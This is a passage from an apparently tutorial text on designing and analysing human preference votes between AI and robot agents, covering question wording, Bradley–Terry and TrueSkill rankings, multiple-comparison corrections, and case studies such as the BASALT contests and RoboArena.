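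This argument covers only the first two of the four claims in the table. "Jump like a real human" can also mean that the body moves as a human body would, with realistic timing and forces. A researcher using the humanoid to study sports injuries needs that kind of realism, and should compare the humanoid's jumps with measurements of real jumpers. Even when appearance is the goal, a vote between two agents only shows which looks more human. To find out whether either looks human enough, researchers would need to include recordings of people, as Milani and colleagues did.

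### Better questions, better views and separate measures

The simplest remedy is to decide what the result should show and ask about that. Milani and colleagues suggest describing the situation that judges should imagine, or asking about both interpretations to make the contrast obvious. For the jumping humanoid, judges could read: "Imagine a person jumping straight up from a standing position. Which figure moves more like that person?" In a pilot, a few judges could explain the question in their own words to reveal any misunderstandings.

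Researchers should also ask about one quality at a time. Shi and colleagues told their judges to consider whether the robot's behaviour was reasonable, whether its path was stable, safe and repeatable, and whether the clip would make good training data. The judges recorded all of this on one slider. HOCALT's clear win therefore doesn't show that its movements were safer, because judges may have preferred them for another reason. A single clip also can't show whether a movement is repeatable.

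A judge who likes one clip may favour it on every question, so majorities on four separate questions may reflect one overall impression. Asking different judges about each quality avoids this but needs more people. Asking more questions also makes a false positive more likely. If 20 judges answer four unrelated questions about two equally good clips, at least one result will be significant in about 16% of tests. To reduce this risk, researchers can name one main question in advance, or require 16 votes instead of 15 on each of the four.

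Asking judges for reasons may also help. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) had judges compare videos of two robot policies in the same simulated scene, and found that requiring them to justify each choice in writing made their judgements more accurate. Since people can invent convincing reasons for preferring one of two identical clips, written reasons are probably more useful for keeping judges attentive than for proving them right.

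Showing each attempt from two directions would fix several of the errors described above. A side view would have shown the gap between the robot hand and the object, and an overhead view would have shown how far each humanoid ran. Lines on the ground would also make speed easier to judge, and an arrow could show the robot dog's current command. Both methods' clips need the same views and markings, or the presentation could influence the vote.

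Judges should see whole episodes where possible, because short clips often miss rare failures. Suppose a humanoid falls once a minute on average, at random times. A ten-second clip will include at least one fall 15% of the time, compared with 63% for a one-minute clip. If an episode is too long to watch, researchers can choose the excerpt at random and report how many falls happened outside it.

Finally, anything that researchers can measure should appear beside the vote and not be left to the judges. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robots that adapt to personal preferences, reports how often the robot completes the task and how well it satisfies the preference as two separate figures. The second figure is

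SA = (1/N) Σ sₙdₙ

where N is the number of attempts, sₙ is 1 if attempt n succeeds and 0 if it fails, and dₙ is how well the attempt satisfies the preference, from 0 to 1. Failed attempts therefore count as zero. If a robot succeeds 60% of the time and has an SA of 45%, dividing the second figure by the first gives an average satisfaction of 75% when it succeeds. From the 45% alone, a reader could not tell whether the robot often fails or often ignores what the person wants.

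The Eureka paper reported speed alongside the vote, so readers can choose the humanoid that won 15 to 5 if they want a pleasant-looking runner, or the one that lost if they need a fast one. If the paper had also reported falls and joint forces, readers could have chosen the safer one.

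## Comparing more than two methods

Two methods form one pair, six form 15 and ten form 45. Researchers who compare several methods have to combine the vote counts from many pairs into one ranking, and each extra pair makes it more likely that at least one majority is due to chance.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise votes into a ranking by giving each method a positive number called its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

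P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so 4 and 2 mean the same as 2 and 1. The log-odds of a vote for A are ln a − ln b, so the model places methods on a line much as Thurstone's does, with a slightly different curve.

Suppose judges cast 30 votes on each pair of three methods:

| Pair | Actual votes | Votes predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---:|---:|
| A against B | 18 to 12 | 20 to 10 |
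| A against C | 26 to 4 | 24 to 6 |
| B against C | 18 to 12 | 20 to 10 |

In total, A won 44 votes, B won 30 and C won 16. The best-fitting strengths are the ones that predict exactly these totals. To find them by hand, start with every strength at 1 and keep replacing each one using a formula like this one for A:

new a = 44 / (30/(a + b) + 30/(a + c))

The first round gives 1.47 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.53 for C. The second gives 1.62, 0.95 and 0.46. The ratio of A to B to C eventually settles at 4 : 2 : 1. At those values, A should win 4/6 of its 30 votes against B and 4/5 of its 30 against C, or 20 + 24 = 44 votes in total.

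The model matches the totals but not every count, though the gaps here are small enough to be due to chance (a chi-squared test gives p = 0.15). It can also predict results for pairs that nobody compared. For example, if A is twice as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, A should get 80% of the votes against C.

### TrueSkill

TrueSkill, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel published in 2006, stores two numbers for each agent: a mean μ, its estimated skill, and a standard deviation σ, the uncertainty of that estimate. Every vote updates both agents. The winner's mean rises by σ_w²v/c and the loser's falls by σ_l²v/c, where

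c = √(2β² + σ_w² + σ_l²)

t = (μ_w − μ_l)/c

v = φ(t)/Φ(t)

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at t, Φ is the area under the curve to the left of t, and β is how much an agent's performance varies from one comparison to the next. The update also shrinks each agent's σ², multiplying it by 1 − (σ²/c²)·v(v + t).

With the usual settings, a new agent starts with a mean μ of 25 and an uncertainty σ of 8.33, and β is 4.17. If one new agent beats another, their means become 29.2 and 20.8, and both uncertainties fall to 7.19. If a new agent instead beats an established one with a mean of 30 and an uncertainty of 1, the newcomer's mean rises by 7.7 and the established agent's falls by 0.1, because one surprising vote is weak evidence against a long record.

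*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) recommends TrueSkill over Elo, the chess rating system, partly because Elo doesn't estimate uncertainty. TrueSkill can still underestimate uncertainty, because it treats votes as independent even when several come from the same judge or concern the same clip.

Both models also assume that one number describes a method against every opponent, for every judge and on every task.

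### Preferences that form a cycle

That assumption can fail even when every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the population cares most about height and ranks three jumps A, B, C. Another third cares most about smooth landings and ranks them B, C, A. The rest look for bent knees and rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a pattern called intransitivity.

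If 60 new judges compare each pair, the expected result for each pair is 40 to 20, with a p-value of 0.013. But each method gets 60 votes in total, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% share for every pair. A reader who saw only the strengths would think the jumps were indistinguishable.

Unequal numbers of votes can make this worse. Suppose A and B receive 300 votes and the other two pairs receive 30 each, with the same two-thirds majorities. A now comes first with 1.8 times B's strength, and C falls between them. If B and C had received the 300 votes instead, B would have come first, so the leader here depends on which pair the researchers tested most.

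To detect a cycle, researchers can compare the model's predictions with the actual count for each pair. The chi-squared test that gave p = 0.15 for the earlier example gives p < 0.00001 when each method beats the next 40 to 20 in a cycle. Readers need the counts to run this test, so researchers should publish the full table of pairwise counts alongside any ranking.

### The BASALT contests

The BASALT contests show how much effort it takes to rank agents by human votes. Teams trained agents to do four Minecraft tasks that are hard to score: find a cave, build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen animals beside a village house, and build a house in the village's style. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to choose the most informative pairs and keep collecting votes until the ranking was reasonably stable.

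Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that ranking the competing agents took thousands of comparisons. Paid contractors watched two agents attempt the same task from the same starting world and chose the one that did it better. The organisers calculated each team's TrueSkill score on each task, then subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation across teams. If that standard deviation was below 1, they divided by 1 instead, so that tiny differences between similar agents would not count for much.

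| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Average of the four | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

KAIROS had the lowest score of these three teams on three of the four tasks, but it won the contest because its waterfall score was high enough to make up for the rest. If the organisers had instead counted how many tasks each team won against each rival, obsidian would have beaten both of the others by three tasks to one.

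Shah and colleagues think a second evaluation could plausibly reorder the top three, although the gap to fourth place (0.05) was large. A public leaderboard during the contest had too few votes to be reliable, and its ranking was completely different from the final one.

The organisers of the 2022 contest recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that workers needed a long record of accepted work and had to pass a Minecraft quiz. They also had to justify each choice in writing, and the organisers removed 417 answers with poor justifications, such as duplicates or irrelevant text. This left 3,049 answers from 65 people. Judges called a draw in 28% to 44% of comparisons, depending on the task. The figure was 80% in 2021, but both the agents and the judges were different that year.

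The website chose the pairs that would most reduce TrueSkill's uncertainty, and again used the same starting world for both agents. The judging took 273 hours and cost $14,849, or nearly $5 for each valid answer. At that price, a 20-vote test would cost about $100.

Few of these votes went to any one pair. The data cover 17 agents, which make 136 pairs on each of four tasks, so the average pair received only 5.6 votes per task, compared with 20 for the jumping humanoids. The extra votes made the comparison broader, since each agent took part in about 90 comparisons per task, against many opponents and in several starting worlds.

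For reference, the 17 agents included two expert human players, who averaged 2.43 and 2.17, and an agent that acted at random, which scored −1.35. The winning team, GoUp, scored 0.73, so it was clearly the best entry but still far below the expert players, which a vote between two agents could not have shown.

### False alarms among many pairs

If six methods are equally good and researchers test all 15 pairs at the 5% level, the expected number of false alarms is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. (With exact tests on 20 votes per pair, the expected number is slightly lower, at 0.62.)

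The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 15 tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/15 = 0.0033. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the tests at or below 5%, even if the tests are related because the same judges voted on every pair.

The Holm correction gives the same guarantee but misses fewer real differences. Researchers sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on. They stop at the first p-value above its threshold and treat it and all larger ones as not significant.

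In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues used 15 pairwise tests to check whether the tone of the judges' written reasons differed between six of the BASALT agents. Eight p-values were below one in a million, far under the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/15 = 0.0033. The next smallest, 0.005 for GoUp against the random agent, was not significant under Bonferroni but would have been under Holm, where its threshold would be 0.05/7 = 0.0071.

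### The GEMS study

*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GEMS, a system that adds habits, such as touching one's nose while thinking, to an agent's goal-directed behaviour. The paper compares GEMS with a version without habits (Goal-only), three earlier systems and real human behaviour. In one study 53 people judged written sequences of behaviour, and in another 41 judged videos. Each person voted once on each of the 15 pairs, choosing the behaviour that seemed more human-like.

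GEMS beat Goal-only by 35 votes to 18 on the written sequences (p = 0.027) and by 28 to 13 on the videos (p = 0.028). Either result would have lost significance if one person who chose GEMS had chosen Goal-only instead.

Neither result is significant after correcting for 15 tests. Bonferroni would require 38 of 53 votes in one study and 31 of 41 in the other. Holm doesn't change the outcome, because a p-value of 0.027 or 0.028 can pass only at the final threshold of 0.05, which applies to the largest of the 15 p-values. Both studies had a larger one, because the votes between GEMS and real people were nearly even, at 23 to 30 and 19 to 22.

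Whether 15 is the right number depends on what the researchers planned. Bao and colleagues write that they ran the studies to find out whether habits make behaviour seem more human and how close GEMS comes to real people. The comparison with Goal-only follows from that purpose, so they don't seem to have picked it for its result. If it was the one main comparison in each study, there were only two tests to correct for. But their account of the studies mentions no preregistered plan or correction, and a purpose stated in a finished paper can't show what they had decided before the votes came in.

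Even with two tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.025, and both results narrowly miss it. The correction is harsh here because the two studies' results agree. Together, 63 of 94 people preferred GEMS. If neither group had a preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 790 times. The habits probably make the behaviour seem more human in at least one of the two formats, though the evidence for the videos alone is weaker.

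The other pairs also help estimate the size of the preference. Since every pair received the same number of votes, the overall win rates in the paper are enough to fit a Bradley–Terry model. The fit gives GEMS 61% against Goal-only on the written sequences, compared with 66% in the direct vote. For the videos, the fit gives 67% and the direct vote 68%.

Bao and colleagues also take the close votes between GEMS and real people as a sign that GEMS is believable. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the two are equally convincing, because the 95% Wilson interval for GEMS's share of the vote on the written sequences runs from 31% to 57%.

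### Rankings of robot policies

In *RoboArena*, evaluators choose their own task and scene, then run two anonymous policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions. The tasks vary widely, but the Bradley–Terry model assumes every comparison takes place under the same conditions. A specialised policy may win on one kind of task and lose overall. A very easy or very hard task may not reveal a difference between two policies.

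RoboArena therefore extends the Bradley–Terry model. The extended model uses only the votes to sort comparisons into groups of similar tasks. It gives each group a difficulty and each policy an adjustment for that group. In effect, policy A beats policy B when A succeeds and B fails. If both policies succeed 95% of the time on an easy task, A wins only 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of attempts, and most attempts do not help to rank them. The extended model's ranking matched the reference scores better than Elo or plain Bradley–Terry did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking of seven policies.

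*RoboColosseum* used a stricter measure and needed many more comparisons. It ran 5,699 blind comparisons of eight AI systems at 124 sites and ranked the systems by whether each attempt succeeded, adjusting for task difficulty. It measured how often smaller samples put two systems in the same order as the full data did. Agreement reached 90% at about 1,123 comparisons and 95% at about 4,755. Eight systems make 28 pairs, so even at 4,755 comparisons one or two pairs were typically still in a different order, even though those samples contained 83% of the full data.

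Choosing pairs carefully saved a lot of work. The chance of testing a pair next was proportional to

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

where V is the estimated variance for that pair and n is the number of comparisons it has had. If two pairs have the same variance, one with five comparisons is 28 times as likely to come up as one with 50. This reached 90% agreement after 400 to 500 comparisons, while choosing pairs uniformly took roughly 1,000.

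Even with more data, rankings differed between situations. When the researchers split the sites into two random halves, the rankings from each half agreed on about 85% of pairs for two types of robot arm, but only 59% for a third, cheaper type. Random rankings would be expected to agree on 50%. In a separate test with extra training for each task, one policy came first on two types of robot but fourth on a humanoid. The tasks also differed between robots, so the robot's body alone may not explain the change.

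### How a few votes can change the leader

Even in a ranking based on thousands of votes, removing a few may change which model comes first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) examines this for Bradley–Terry rankings of chatbots. A ranking counts as robust at a given level if removing that fraction of the votes, whichever votes are chosen, cannot change which models are in the top group. Checking every possible set of votes would take too long, so the method uses an approximation to find the most influential votes, removes them, refits the Bradley–Terry model and checks whether the top group has changed.

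Removing a few votes can change which method ranks first. Suppose eight methods are compared in pairs, with 100 votes per pair and 2,800 in all. A finishes first with 420 wins and B second with 417. Removing four of A's wins over B, or 0.14% of all votes, leaves A with 416 and puts B first.

In this example, a confidence interval would also have shown that the lead was unreliable. Chance typically moves the gap between two such methods by about 20 wins, so a lead of three means very little. Removing the votes that matter most to the result is also a harsher test than losing a few at random. But the total number of votes is still a poor guide to the reliability of first place, which depends on the gap between the top two methods.

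By this measure, the vote on the jumping humanoids was quite robust. Someone would have to remove six of ICPL's 17 votes to make the result non-significant, and 15 to put OpenLoop ahead.

### Using these methods in small video tests

Small video tests can copy several features of the large contests. Researchers can match the starting positions, include clips of people and a clip of a random agent, and report each task separately. The random agent clip and the separate reporting are useful even with 20 judges.

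RoboArena's number of votes is harder to apply to a study that uses a few fixed clips. Each RoboArena comparison uses new attempts on a newly arranged scene, whereas extra votes on the same clips add no new behaviour to judge.

In 2021 the BASALT organisers also retrained the top teams' agents from the submitted code to check whether the original agents were representative of the teams' methods. Shah and colleagues report that the retrained agents behaved similarly to the originals.

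Choosing which pairs to compare based on how uncertain their results are makes sense when each comparison needs a physical robot. For three or four methods shown on video, giving each pair the same number of votes is simpler and prevents a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) from producing a misleading leader.

Researchers can often save more by leaving out pairs they don't need. Suppose they have a new method, two baselines and 60 judges who each vote once. Testing all three pairs gives 20 votes per pair, and with a Bonferroni correction a method needs at least 16 of them for a significant result. If 85% of people prefer the new method to a given baseline, the test has an 83% chance of detecting that preference. If the researchers decide beforehand not to compare the baselines, the two remaining pairs get 30 votes each, a method needs at least 22, and the chance rises to 97%.
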